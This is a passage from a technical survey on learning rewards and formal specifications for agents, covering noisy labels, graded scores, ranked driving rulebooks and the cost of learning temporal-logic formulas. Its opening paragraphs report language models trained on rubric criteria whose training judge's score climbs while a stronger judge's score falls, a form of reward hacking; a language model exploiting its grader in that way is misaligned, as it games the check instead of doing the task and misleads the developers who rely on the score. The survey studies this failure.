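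Training on pass-or-fail criteria can produce the same rise and fall in quality as training on a learned reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on lists of criteria, with another model judging whether each response met each one. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Ignoring about half of the criteria, chosen at random, at each training step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. The fault in these experiments may lie less in the criteria than in the judge, which acts as the labelling function.

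A good check can also look worse as the agent improves. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study tasks where a response must meet two conditions, such as having a correct answer and the right format. Suppose developers assess the format check by how often it scores a successful response above a failed one, with ties counting as half. Once the agent has learned the format, most failures are wrong answers in the right format, which even a perfect format check cannot tell from successes. If q is the share of failures with the right format, a perfect check scores 1 − q/2.

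On school mathematics problems, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, while the learned format check's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. Yet the check still ranked successes above wrongly formatted answers 99.5 per cent of the time. Developers who trusted the low score might retrain the check on the model's latest responses, which contain few format errors to learn from. In an experiment with ECG data, retraining a check on overall success made it worse at detecting what it was meant to detect and led to more violations. Keeping examples of the original failure in the training data prevented this.

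## Learning from noisy demonstrations and labels

A learned objective can also be wrong because its training data were wrong. People mislabel traces, demonstrators make mistakes, and sensors report the wrong tile. These errors affect both reward functions and specifications, but they do the most damage when the learner must fit every label.

### One wrong label

Suppose the true rule is "never touch lava", and someone labels five traces, the last one incorrectly. The table shows how three candidate rules classify the five traces.

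| Trace | Label | "Never touch lava" | "No lava before water" | "Reach a charger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain tile, charger | Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| water, drying tile, charger | Acceptable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| lava, charger | Unacceptable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| plain tile, lava | Unacceptable | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| water, lava, charger | Acceptable (wrong) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

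The wrong label excludes the true rule. A learner that must agree with all five labels needs a longer rule, such as "no lava before water", and a robot following this rule could drive through lava after getting wet. Roy and Huang's learner has the same weakness, since one wrong answer from the teacher permanently removes the intended formula.

An exact learner can usually still find a formula when the data is noisy. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) points out that some formula fits the data whenever no trace has both labels. One can build such a formula by describing the first step at which each acceptable trace differs from each unacceptable one. But its size grows with the square of the number of traces, so it is closer to a copy of the data than a description of the task.

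Allowing the learner one mistake makes "never touch lava" a candidate again, but also admits the shorter formula "reach a charger". A learner biased toward short formulas would therefore choose "reach a charger" over the true rule, and might treat the correct label on "lava, charger" as the mistake. More traces would help if "reach a charger" misclassified a larger share of them than "never touch lava" did, because the designers could then set the permitted error rate between those two shares.

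### What each method assumes about errors

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns lower probability to worse traces, and probabilistic specification inference allows a satisfaction rate below 1, so neither method rules out an objective because of one failed demonstration. Other learners have no model of the demonstrator and search for a formula that misclassifies few traces. They need examples of unacceptable behaviour, because a formula that accepts every trace would classify all the acceptable ones correctly.

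These assumptions affect how much influence one bad trace has. Suppose the robot gets stuck on lava for 20 steps in one of 20 demonstrations and avoids lava in the other 19. The average is one lava step per demonstration, the same as if the robot had spent one step on lava in every demonstration. If the only lava feature is the number of steps on it, maximum-entropy IRL can't distinguish these cases. A specification learner counts 19 demonstrations that avoid lava in the first case and none in the second.

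The yes-or-no form therefore limits the damage from a single very bad trace, but it discards information about how bad the trace was. A reward learner can get the same protection from a feature that records only whether the robot touched lava.

### Allowing some labels to be wrong

Gaglione and colleagues learn formulas from labeled traces using a MaxSAT solver, a SAT solver that satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible instead of all. Some conditions are compulsory, such as that the candidate is a well-formed formula. The optional conditions are that the formula's classification of each trace matches the label. The learner starts with the smallest formulas and increases the size until the share of mismatches falls within a tolerance that the designers choose.

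They tested this on 148 sets of traces generated from common LTL patterns, each with 12 to 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. They then randomly flipped up to 5 per cent of the labels in each set and ran the learners again, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The exact learner in the comparison came from earlier work by Neider and Gavran. Size here is the number of distinct parts in a formula, so "never touch lava" has a size of 3.

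| Learner | Timeouts, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 124 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MaxSAT, 0.1% tolerance | 47 | 130 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| MaxSAT, 5% tolerance | 27 | 87 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxSAT, 10% tolerance | 26 | 40 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Decision tree of small formulas, 5% tolerance | 7 | 38 | 30.9 | 56.6 |

With noisy labels, the exact learner ran out of time on 84 per cent of the sets, and the formulas it found were longer. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, most runs finished within the time limit. The decision tree, shown here with its looser setting for choosing formulas, finished slightly more often, but its formulas were hard to read.

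The experiment measured speed and formula size, but not whether the learner recovered the original formula. The 10 per cent tolerance gives some reason for concern, because it produced shorter formulas even when every label was correct, and a formula shorter than the shortest exact one must misclassify at least one trace. If touching lava is the only fault in 4 per cent of the traces, a learner with this tolerance can omit the lava rule and still count as successful.

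### Errors inside the trace

Sometimes the label is right but the record of what happened is wrong. To handle this, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* considers every trace that differs from the recorded one by at most k changes, where a change switches one proposition on or off at one step. A formula accounts for a recorded trace if it correctly classifies at least one of these alternatives. For example, if a sensor misses the drying tile in an acceptable trace, a single change restores it, so the drying rule can still account for the trace.

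The same freedom can hide real violations. For example, the rule "reach a charger" wrongly accepts the unacceptable trace "lava, charger". But replacing the charger with a plain tile in the record is also a single change, and the rule correctly rejects "lava, plain tile". The learner can therefore explain the label as a failure to recharge and never learn that lava is unacceptable.

The paper tests the method in ten cases, with k equal to 1 in nine of them and 4 in the other. The noise affected one proposition over a stretch of one to four steps. None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to the original, although most keep part of its structure. Three examples show what went wrong:

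| True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| x never holds | x doesn't hold at the first step |
| x eventually holds | x holds at the first step |
| If the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step | If the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied |

If x meant "the robot is on lava", the first learned rule would only forbid the robot from starting on lava. A controller could satisfy the learned air-conditioning rule by never switching the air conditioning on. Gaglione and colleagues' method did worse on the same traces, and in the first case it returned "x always holds". However, the learners could misclassify between 14 and 25 per cent of the traces, and the paper reports no runs on clean data, so noise may not have caused all of these errors.

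Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, model the sensor itself. In their example, a robot moves around a grid of 108 tiles, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not coffee is present. If the robot visits each tile once, the sensor should detect coffee correctly about twice and raise about one false alarm. So when the sensor reports coffee, there is only a 65 per cent chance that coffee is present. With one coffee machine, the chance would be 48 per cent. A hazard that the robot normally avoids may be even rarer, so most reports of it could be false.

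Their method learns a reward machine as the agent trains:

1. It converts each sensor report into a probability that the event happened.
2. It uses these probabilities to sample several definite versions of each trace.
3. It searches for a machine that is short and misclassifies few of the sampled traces. Versions that come up more often carry larger penalties.
4. The agent trains with this machine while keeping track of how probable each machine state is. If these probabilities fit badly with how an episode ended, the method learns a new machine.

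The agent must know for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. Gaglione and colleagues instead assume that the traces are right and some of the labels are wrong. Neither method covers errors in both the trace and the label, as when a sensor misses the water and a supervisor fails to notice that the robot recharged while wet.

Parac and colleagues also warn that valid but rare behaviour can look like sensor noise and be left out of the learned machine. They counter this by generating extra examples from the current machine, though this could also preserve its mistakes. In environments with several levels of noise, their agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory. An earlier version, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), contrasts this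 approach with one by Verginis and colleagues, who improve the labelling function until an ordinary learner can use its output. Since reward machines issue numerical rewards, reward learning can also use these methods to tolerate noise.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

More demonstrations make random slips easier to recognise, but they make a shortcut that every demonstrator takes harder to recognise as a mistake. Suppose the robot, acting at random, reaches the charger dry 10 per cent of the time and wet another 10 per cent. The intended rule is "recharge dry". The table compares candidate rules using Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' score.

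| Demonstrations | Rule with the highest weight | Its advantage over "recharge" |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 1 arrives wet | Recharge dry | 4.4 to 1 |
| 20, of which 2 arrive wet | Recharge dry | 19 to 1 |
| 10, all of which arrive wet | Recharge wet | About 1,000 to 1 |
| 20, all of which arrive wet | Recharge wet | About 1 million to 1 |

If every demonstrator skips the drying tile, the specification learner treats the shortcut as a requirement, because it favours the tightest rule that fits the demonstrations. A reward learner would similarly infer that arriving wet carries no penalty or is even desirable. The behaviour gives neither learner any evidence that the demonstrators were wrong.

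Labels from other people can supply that evidence, but a learner that tolerates noise may discard it. If only one reviewer in 20 knows that charging while wet is dangerous and rejects it, that reviewer's correct labels look just like 5 per cent noise.

People can also provide evidence by writing a specification themselves. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) uses such a specification to correct demonstrations before an agent learns from them. The specification is a temporal behaviour tree, which combines formulas into tasks that an agent must do in order, do in parallel, or try as alternatives. If a demonstration violates the tree, software searches for a similar trajectory that satisfies the tree and roughly obeys the vehicle's physics. Positions from the repaired trajectories then provide extra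 rewards to guide a new agent.

In two simulated navigation tasks, the researchers took 50 demonstrations from an agent trained without any penalty for hitting obstacles, so its errors were systematic. The specification added the missing rule about collisions. Agents trained on the repaired demonstrations always completed their tasks, as did agents trained on an expert-designed reward. The two groups had similar rates of obstacle violations with one robot, but with two robots the rate was 47 per cent lower for the agents trained on repaired demonstrations.

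These agents also received a reward based directly on the specification, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement. Puranic and colleagues didn't vary the share of faulty demonstrations, so the results don't show how much error the method can handle. The method also depends on the specification being right. If someone mistakenly wrote "never get wet", the software would reroute every demonstration that crossed water and dried off properly, removing the evidence against the rule.

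### Sharp thresholds

A small measurement error can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. In a task from Adalat and Belardinelli, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and the pole counts as balanced if it leans by at most 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). A single reading of 0.210 makes the whole trace violate "always balanced".

Suppose the pole leans by a steady 0.199 radians, and the sensor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each reading has about a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance of at least one false violation over 100 steps is about 90 per cent.

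A graded version scores the pole 1 when it is upright and lowers the score steadily to 0 at the limit. "Always" takes the lowest score over the trace, and "eventually" takes the highest. Neither operation magnifies errors, so if every reading is within 0.002 radians of the truth, the final score is within about 0.01 of its correct value. A specification learner using these scores could treat a near miss as weak evidence instead of a full counterexample, much as Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost distinguishes a brief failure from a long one.

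Graded scores can also help an agent learn to satisfy a formula it already has. With a yes-or-no reward, the agent may get no useful feedback until it succeeds. Adalat and Belardinelli compared the two kinds of reward in 12 simulated environments, measuring how much of the task agents completed on average over training. Agents completed more with graded rewards in 11 of them. The largest difference was in a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Average completion there was 95 per cent with graded rewards and 5 per cent with yes-or-no rewards.

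The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world where yes-or-no rewards reached 62 per cent and graded ones 59 per cent. The researchers note that in grid worlds a simple distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so it can lead the agent towards a dead end. Handwritten rewards did better than graded ones in nine of the 12 environments. In the pole task, the completion measure averaged the same two graded quantities that the agent trained on, which probably favoured the graded reward.

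This form of grading still gives all violations the same score, so a pole just past the limit and one lying flat both get 0. The measure that Puranic and colleagues use continues below zero, so a severe violation can score lower than a slight one.

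## Trade-offs, degrees and conflicting rules

How badly an agent fails can matter more than how often. Suppose designers have to choose between two policies for the same task:

| Policy | Succeeds | Fails harmlessly | Fails catastrophically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Suppose option A satisfies the specification 90 per cent of the time and otherwise causes a catastrophe, while option B satisfies it 89 per cent of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification chooses A, because every failure scores 0. Adding "and cause no catastrophe" to the specification doesn't change either probability, because A's catastrophes already counted as failures. A reward function can easily separate the two options. If success earns 1 and a harmless failure earns 0, any penalty above 0.1 for a catastrophe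 makes B the better choice.

Logic can also express the preference for B, but it takes two specifications. Designers could require the agent to satisfy "cause no catastrophe" with a probability of at least 99 per cent and, within that limit, to maximise its chance of completing the task. A single formula doesn't specify the limit or which goal comes first, so the designers have to decide both.

### When every option breaks a rule

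Suppose a cyclist has fallen in front of a car whose specification forbids hitting anyone, blocking the road and crossing a solid line. Driving on would hit the cyclist, stopping would block the road, and the only way round crosses the line. All three options violate the specification and score 0, so crossing the line ranks no higher than running the cyclist over.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a Waymo car swerved into the next lane, and nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it.

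One way to handle conflicting rules is to write exceptions into them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and another layer allows the car to cross carefully to pass a stalled vehicle. Human drivers can appeal to the similar legal doctrine of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm.

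A rule with exceptions is still an ordinary specification, so software can check it. But someone has to foresee each exception and word it narrowly. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. An exception for "obstacles" might permit that too. Learning the exceptions from demonstrations would be hard, because few demonstrations include a fallen cyclist.

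### Recasting degrees as pass or fail

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that "win the race" can stand in for "run as fast as possible". Suppose, for example, that a runner has a 1 per cent chance of losing at every step. The chance of winning a run of n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, or 61 per cent for 50 steps and 55 per cent for 60. An agent that maximises its chance of winning therefore prefers to finish in fewer steps.

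The non-zero risk at each step that they mention is not enough to make the agent run, because the risk must also not rise too much with speed. If running takes 50 steps with a 2 per cent risk at each, and walking takes 100 steps with a 0.5 per cent risk at each, the agent wins 36 per cent of the time by running and 61 per cent by walking, so it walks.

The recast task also contains an unstated trade-off. With a 1 per cent risk per step, saving ten steps justifies up to a 9.6 per cent chance of a fall that loses the race, but with a 0.1 per cent risk it justifies only about 1 per cent. The risk per step acts as a discount, because an agent would also get the expression 0.99ⁿ from a reward of 1 at the finish and a discount factor of 0.99.

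Maximising the chance of passing works when the risk is a fact about something people care about. An ambulance crew wants the patient to arrive alive, and how fast the patient's chances fall is a medical question. When people only prefer a faster run, designers would have to invent the risk, for example with a lottery that passes a ten-minute run 90 per cent of the time and a twelve-minute run 80 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised its chance of passing would then act as if the two runs earned rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Designers can turn any score between 0 and 1 into a pass-or-fail task this way, but they still have to choose the lottery's probabilities.

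### Measuring the violation

Signal temporal logic has a built-in measure of degree, called robustness. If the rule is "stay at least 1 metre from the cyclist", the robustness at each moment is the clearance in metres minus 1. "And" takes the lowest value among the conditions it joins, just as "always" takes the lowest value over time in the graded scores for the pole task. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

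An agent that maximises robustness can choose between bad options, but it may pick the worse one. Suppose the car can squeeze past the cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare, for a robustness of −0.6, or cross the line by 0.8 metres, for a robustness of −0.8. It squeezes past, because a metre of missing clearance lowers robustness as much as a metre over the line.

When rules measure different quantities, the choice of units can determine which violation scores worse. Exceeding the speed limit by 2 km/h scores −2, which is worse than the −0.6 for passing 0.6 metres too close. In metres per second, the same excess scores −0.56, which is slightly better.

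Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so being 0.8 metres over the line for a second counts the same as being there for ten minutes. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost has the opposite weakness. It counts only the time steps in violation, so two steps a centimetre over the line are penalised more than one step two metres over. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 20 is also penalised only 12 per cent as much as one at the start, so an agent that has to break a rule does better to delay it.

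Chang and colleagues had to adjust their measures of how badly a car breaks a rule by hand. For the rule about staying on the road, they added a term for distance to the area of the car outside the road, because that area stops growing once the whole car has left. For clearance from other vehicles, they note that scoring the worst moment favours avoiding any single extreme violation, while adding up all the violations penalises many small ones.

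A graded score doesn't make an agent look ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck. A planner that uses only the robustness score for the next few seconds follows the rules until it nears a traffic sign, and by then it can't avoid breaking a rule.

### Weights or strict ranking

Designers can give each rule a weight, or they can rank the rules and choose between two options using the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Suppose the car can pass the cyclist now, a little too close, or wait until someone has helped the cyclist off the road. The weight below is how many seconds of delay count as much as one centimetre of missing clearance.

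| Missing clearance if the car passes now | Delay if it waits | Weight of 5 | Weight of 20 | Clearance ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 600 s | Pass | Pass | Wait |
| 60 cm | 600 s | Pass | Wait | Wait |
| 60 cm | 3,000 s | Pass | Pass | Wait |

With a weight of 20, the car behaves sensibly for the ten-minute delay, but when the delay is 50 minutes it passes the cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare. A weight of 100 prevents this until the delay exceeds 100 minutes. The lava penalty had the same problem. Ranking clearance first prevents the close pass for every delay, but the car then waits 50 minutes, or a day, to gain a single centimetre.

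Weights work better if each rule is treated as either broken or not. Chang and colleagues use a score in which the penalty for breaking a rule is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in order, the penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking all the others together. These weights reproduce the strict ranking exactly, but the score no longer distinguishes a slight violation from a severe one.

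In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use weights that differ by orders of magnitude for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit at a lower level can outweigh a safety violation. Their planner also squares each violation, so a small one adds very little penalty. If safety had a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would add a penalty of 0.1, less than the 0.25 for a comfort violation of 0.5.

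They accept this because strict ranking would require solving several optimisation problems in sequence every time the car replans, which it does ten times a second. In 150 simulated scenarios, average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers' average, although compliance with three of the rules fell by 2 to 3 points. Well-chosen weights can therefore work in ordinary traffic, but these results are little evidence of how they work in the rare cases where the trade-offs are extreme.

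### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known system of ranked rules, which was developed for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every outcome a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The rule against hitting people, for example, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision at least slows down.

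A rulebook ranks rules by priority but can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher rule. If every pair of rules is ranked, this works like alphabetical order, and the highest rule on which the outcomes differ decides which is better. Censi and colleagues point out that minimum-violation planning, a method for finding the behaviour that breaks the rules least, uses the same comparison.

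If a rulebook ranks "no collisions" above "don't cross a double solid line", the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle, even if nobody foresaw that case. For any set of options, the rulebook identifies a best one, or several that it doesn't rank above one another. A rulebook can therefore rank three policies from best to worst, while a single formula must leave two of them tied, as Subramani and colleagues showed.

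But the order can have harsh consequences. In one simulation, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault ranked above avoiding those that were someone else's, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed, because no reduction in speed could outweigh being at fault.

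An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences on the higher rule, but this can make the choice circular. Suppose differences below 5 centimetres count as ties:

| Option | Missing clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 cm | 600 s |
| Y | 4 cm | 300 s |
| Z | 8 cm | 0 s |

Y beats X and Z beats Y because each is quicker, but X beats Z because the 8-centimetre difference between them is too large to ignore. Rounding each measurement to fixed steps avoids this cycle, though two options only a millimetre apart can then count as different if they fall on either side of a step.

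Ranked rules can still involve weights in practice. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, so each group would contain many rules. They allow designers to combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. In their test of a lane change near a junction, the choice of weight changed the car's path.

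The right order of rules also depends on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to its side of the road. They adjust the order of rule groups to fit people's choices between trajectories, but even before this adjustment the order agrees with about 81 per cent of those choices.

### Learning preferences beneath fixed rules

A system can learn what people like while some rules stay fixed. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) start with a handwritten traffic rule and learn positive weights for its parts and for different moments. Multiplying the robustness values by these positive weights never changes their sign. Whatever weights the system learns, a trace that obeys the rule scores above 0 and one that breaks it scores below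 0, so a passenger who prefers to roll slowly through stop signs can't teach the car to do so.

Eight people chose the approach they preferred from each of 50 pairs of simulated approaches to a stop sign and 50 pairs at a pedestrian crossing. All the approaches obeyed the law. On pairs held back for testing, the learned weights predicted 77 per cent of choices at the stop sign and 91 per cent at the crossing. Two standard preference learners did about as well at the stop sign and slightly worse at the crossing.

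The researchers then used one participant's data to test pairs in which one approach broke the law. Their method is guaranteed to choose the lawful approach and did so every time, while the standard learners did so in 40 and 31 per cent of pairs. But those learners' training data had included no unlawful approaches. After training with 50 examples, they chose the lawful one in 87 and 100 per cent of pairs, though still without a guarantee. A reward learner could also have this guarantee if its designers made every unlawful trace score below every lawful one.

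The stop sign also shows a limit of robustness. "Speed equals zero" has no margin, so even a perfect stop scores 0, and the measure can't rank one lawful stop above another. The researchers replaced the condition with a signal that is either plus or minus infinity. This lets the system rank lawful stops, but rolling past the sign at walking pace and racing past it both score minus infinity.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) extends the method to rankings and demonstrations. The earlier version sampled weights at random or improved them gradually, so it could miss the best ones. The new version takes logarithms, which turn products of weights into sums, so it can find weights that fit as many of the stated preferences as possible.

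However, there may be no choice of weights that fits them all. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) considers the rule "x and y are both at least 0" and four traces with (x, y) values of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The score is the smaller of the weighted x and the weighted y. Changing the weights produces only six of the 24 possible rankings. (The paper lists seven, but two of them can't occur, and it leaves out one that can.) No weights rank both extreme traces above both middle ones, so the system can't learn that someone dislikes compromises.

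Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy has its own weights. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. The original rule and both doubled versions permit exactly the same behaviour, so you can't tell which preferences a formula can capture from what it permits.

### The case for rigid rules

Some prohibitions are meant to rule out trade-offs. A hospital that forbids experiments on patients without their consent doesn't want a robot to reconsider when the expected benefit is large. If the robot only faced a penalty, however high, it would still run the experiment when the expected benefit was large enough to outweigh it.

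A rigid ranking also protects against errors elsewhere in the objective. Suppose the car uses a weight of 20, and a learning error makes it treat each second of delay as ten times as bad as it is. The penalty is then 6,000 for waiting ten minutes and 1,200 for passing the cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare, so the car passes. If clearance ranks first, the car waits despite the error. Censi and colleagues similarly argue for learning local driving habits from data while keeping safety rules at the top of the ranking, where they say even malicious data can't compromise them.

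Giving a rule strict priority over other goals works best when the agent can be sure of obeying it, usually by doing nothing. If a car chooses policies by their probability of a collision before it considers anything else, it will stay parked, because every trip carries some risk. Designers can instead set an acceptable level of risk, but this still means making a trade-off, once and in advance.

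Strict ranking protects a mistaken rule as firmly as a correct one. If a recharge robot wrongly learns "never get wet" and ranks it first, it will not cross the water however urgently it needs power. Censi and colleagues therefore have people write the top-ranked rules and use learning mostly for lower-ranked ones, such as how much space to leave around a parked car.

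## The cost of learning and pursuing larger specifications

Censi and colleagues estimated that it would take about 200 rules to cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore. The learned specifications described so far contain only a handful. With a longer specification, the learner has more formulas to search, someone has to supply more propositions, and an agent needs more experience to learn to satisfy the specification.

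### How candidates multiply

Suppose a formula can use "not", "next" (something holds at the following step), "eventually" and "always", and can join two parts with "and", "or" or "until". Its size is the number of symbols, not counting brackets. With four propositions there are four formulas of size 1 and 16 of size 2, because any of the first four operators can go in front of any proposition. The numbers then grow quickly:

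| Size | Formulas with 4 propositions | Formulas with 8 propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 | 320 |
| 5 | 6,784 | 29,696 |
| 8 | 4.6 million | 40 million |
| 17 | 3.5 quadrillion | 250 quadrillion |

The formula for the whole recharge task has about 17 symbols.

Learners can skip some formulas on these lists because many are equivalent, such as "eventually eventually p" and "eventually p". Some learners also limit how deeply temporal operators can nest. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that formulas with more than three levels are considered hard to interpret and are uncommon among widely used patterns. Even with such limits, Roy and Huang's learner sometimes had 5.1 million candidates to consider.

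Learning from demonstrations takes longer per candidate, because the learner also has to work out how often random behaviour would satisfy each rule. The gridworld search for the drying rule went through 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, so 4.6 million would take about five and a half days at that pace. A reward learner that uses a weighted sum avoids this growth, since each extra feature adds only one weight.

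### Why no shortcut is known

A cleverer search might avoid looking at most of the candidates, but there are limits to how much this can help. In *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, Bordais, Neider and Roy study the problem of deciding whether any formula within a given size limit accepts all of a set of acceptable traces and rejects all of a set of unacceptable ones. They prove that this problem is NP-complete if formulas can use even one joining operator, such as "and" or "until", any number of times. A proposed formula is then easy to check, but no known method always finds a suitable one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

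The difficulty has little to do with time. One of their examples, adapted to a robot that records which rooms it has visited, has three acceptable traces and one unacceptable trace:

| Trace | Rooms visited |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kitchen, hall, study |
| Acceptable | Hall, garage |
| Acceptable | Kitchen, garage |
| Unacceptable | None |

No single room appears in all three acceptable traces, so the shortest formula must name two, such as "kitchen or garage". With hundreds of rooms and traces, finding the fewest rooms that cover every acceptable trace is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

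A reward learner would face the same problem if it had to use as few features as possible to score every acceptable trace above the unacceptable one, because each acceptable trace must contain a room with a non-zero weight. Reward learners usually avoid this by putting small weights on many features, which makes the reward easier to find but harder to read.

Specifications written as automata are also hard to learn. Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with a given number of states can fit a set of labelled examples. The algorithm that searches among automata for the recharge task has to look in every round for small automata that fit labelled examples.

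The problem becomes much easier if designers fix the number of joining operators in advance and leave out "until" and its relatives. Bordais and colleagues show that long chains of the other operators can be reduced to shorter ones. For instance, "eventually always eventually p" means the same as "always eventually p" on an endless trace. With four propositions and delays of up to nine steps, only about 400 different formulas without joining operators remain.

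The search time then grows polynomially with the number of propositions and the size limit, but it still grows exponentially with the number of joining operators. There are about 26 billion ways to choose four of those 400 pieces in order, not counting the different ways to join them. A specification with 200 rules needs 199 "ands" to connect them.

### What current learners manage

These are worst-case results, and many real tasks are easier. Early programs were designed to find the shortest formula that fits the examples. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, turned the search into a series of SAT problems, which guaranteed a smallest formula. Their second algorithm could handle hundreds of examples but lacked that guarantee. According to the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), later, faster learners typically lack it too.

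Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, present a program called BOLT that searches exhaustively for small formulas and takes shortcuts for larger ones:

1. It builds formulas in order of size, up to size 8. For each formula and trace, it stores a row of bits that shows at which steps the formula holds. If the row for "yellow" is 0010, the row for "next yellow" is 0100, so the computer only has to shift the bits.
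2. If two formulas have the same rows on every example, it keeps only one of them.
3. If no formula fits all the labels, it joins the stored formulas with "and" and "or", keeping only the 100 most accurate combinations of each size.
4. If that fails too, it splits the examples into smaller groups, finds a formula for each group and joins the results.

BOLT was tested against Scarlet, the leading earlier program for ordinary processors, on 15,595 tasks with traces of 16 to 64 steps. Each program had 60 seconds per task. The table shows the share of tasks for which each program found a formula that fitted every label.

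| Tasks | Scarlet | BOLT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 92% |
| Several things must happen, in any order | 72% | 60% |
| One acceptable trace and many near misses | 0.6% | 61% |

BOLT's formulas were on average about 1 per cent longer than the shortest that any of the tested programs found, while Scarlet's were 15 per cent longer. A 2024 program that checks many formulas at once on a graphics processor couldn't handle traces of 64 steps or more, but it solved 99 per cent of the 11,038 tasks with shorter traces, compared with 93 per cent for BOLT. Both took about 2.5 seconds on average for the tasks they solved.

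Scarlet solved only three of the 500 near-miss tasks. These tasks matter most for safety because each unacceptable trace differs from the acceptable one in only a few bits, much as a loophole can look almost like proper behaviour.

A program succeeded in these tests if its formula fitted the labels, even if it wasn't equivalent to the formula that had produced them. BOLT's last step makes this easier by combining stored formulas. If these can distinguish each acceptable trace from each unacceptable one, BOLT can always find a formula that fits the labels given enough time, but that formula may be a combination of parts that each fit only a few traces.

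### Facts without a proposition

Even with a fast search, a formula can mention only facts that the labelling function outputs. Suppose the recharge robot has propositions for chargers and lava but none for water. The learner then cannot distinguish the trace "water, charger" from "plain tile, charger". If a teacher rejects the first and accepts the second, no formula can agree with both labels, and this conflict at least shows that something is missing. But a learner that tolerates noise may treat the conflict as a labelling error, and one that is trained only on successful demonstrations will never encounter it.

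The learner may also rely on a stand-in for water. If all the water on the training map is near a pool, and "near the pool" is a proposition, the learner can use that proposition instead. The rule would then fail if the robot met a puddle anywhere else.

Supplying every proposition that might matter would make the search much larger. In a home with 50 objects, "this object is on top of that one" alone gives 2,450 propositions. With the operators used above, p propositions produce 16p + 3p² formulas of size 3, so these 2,450 would produce about 18 million, more than four propositions produce at size 8. A small vocabulary keeps the search manageable but is more likely to lack a proposition that matters.

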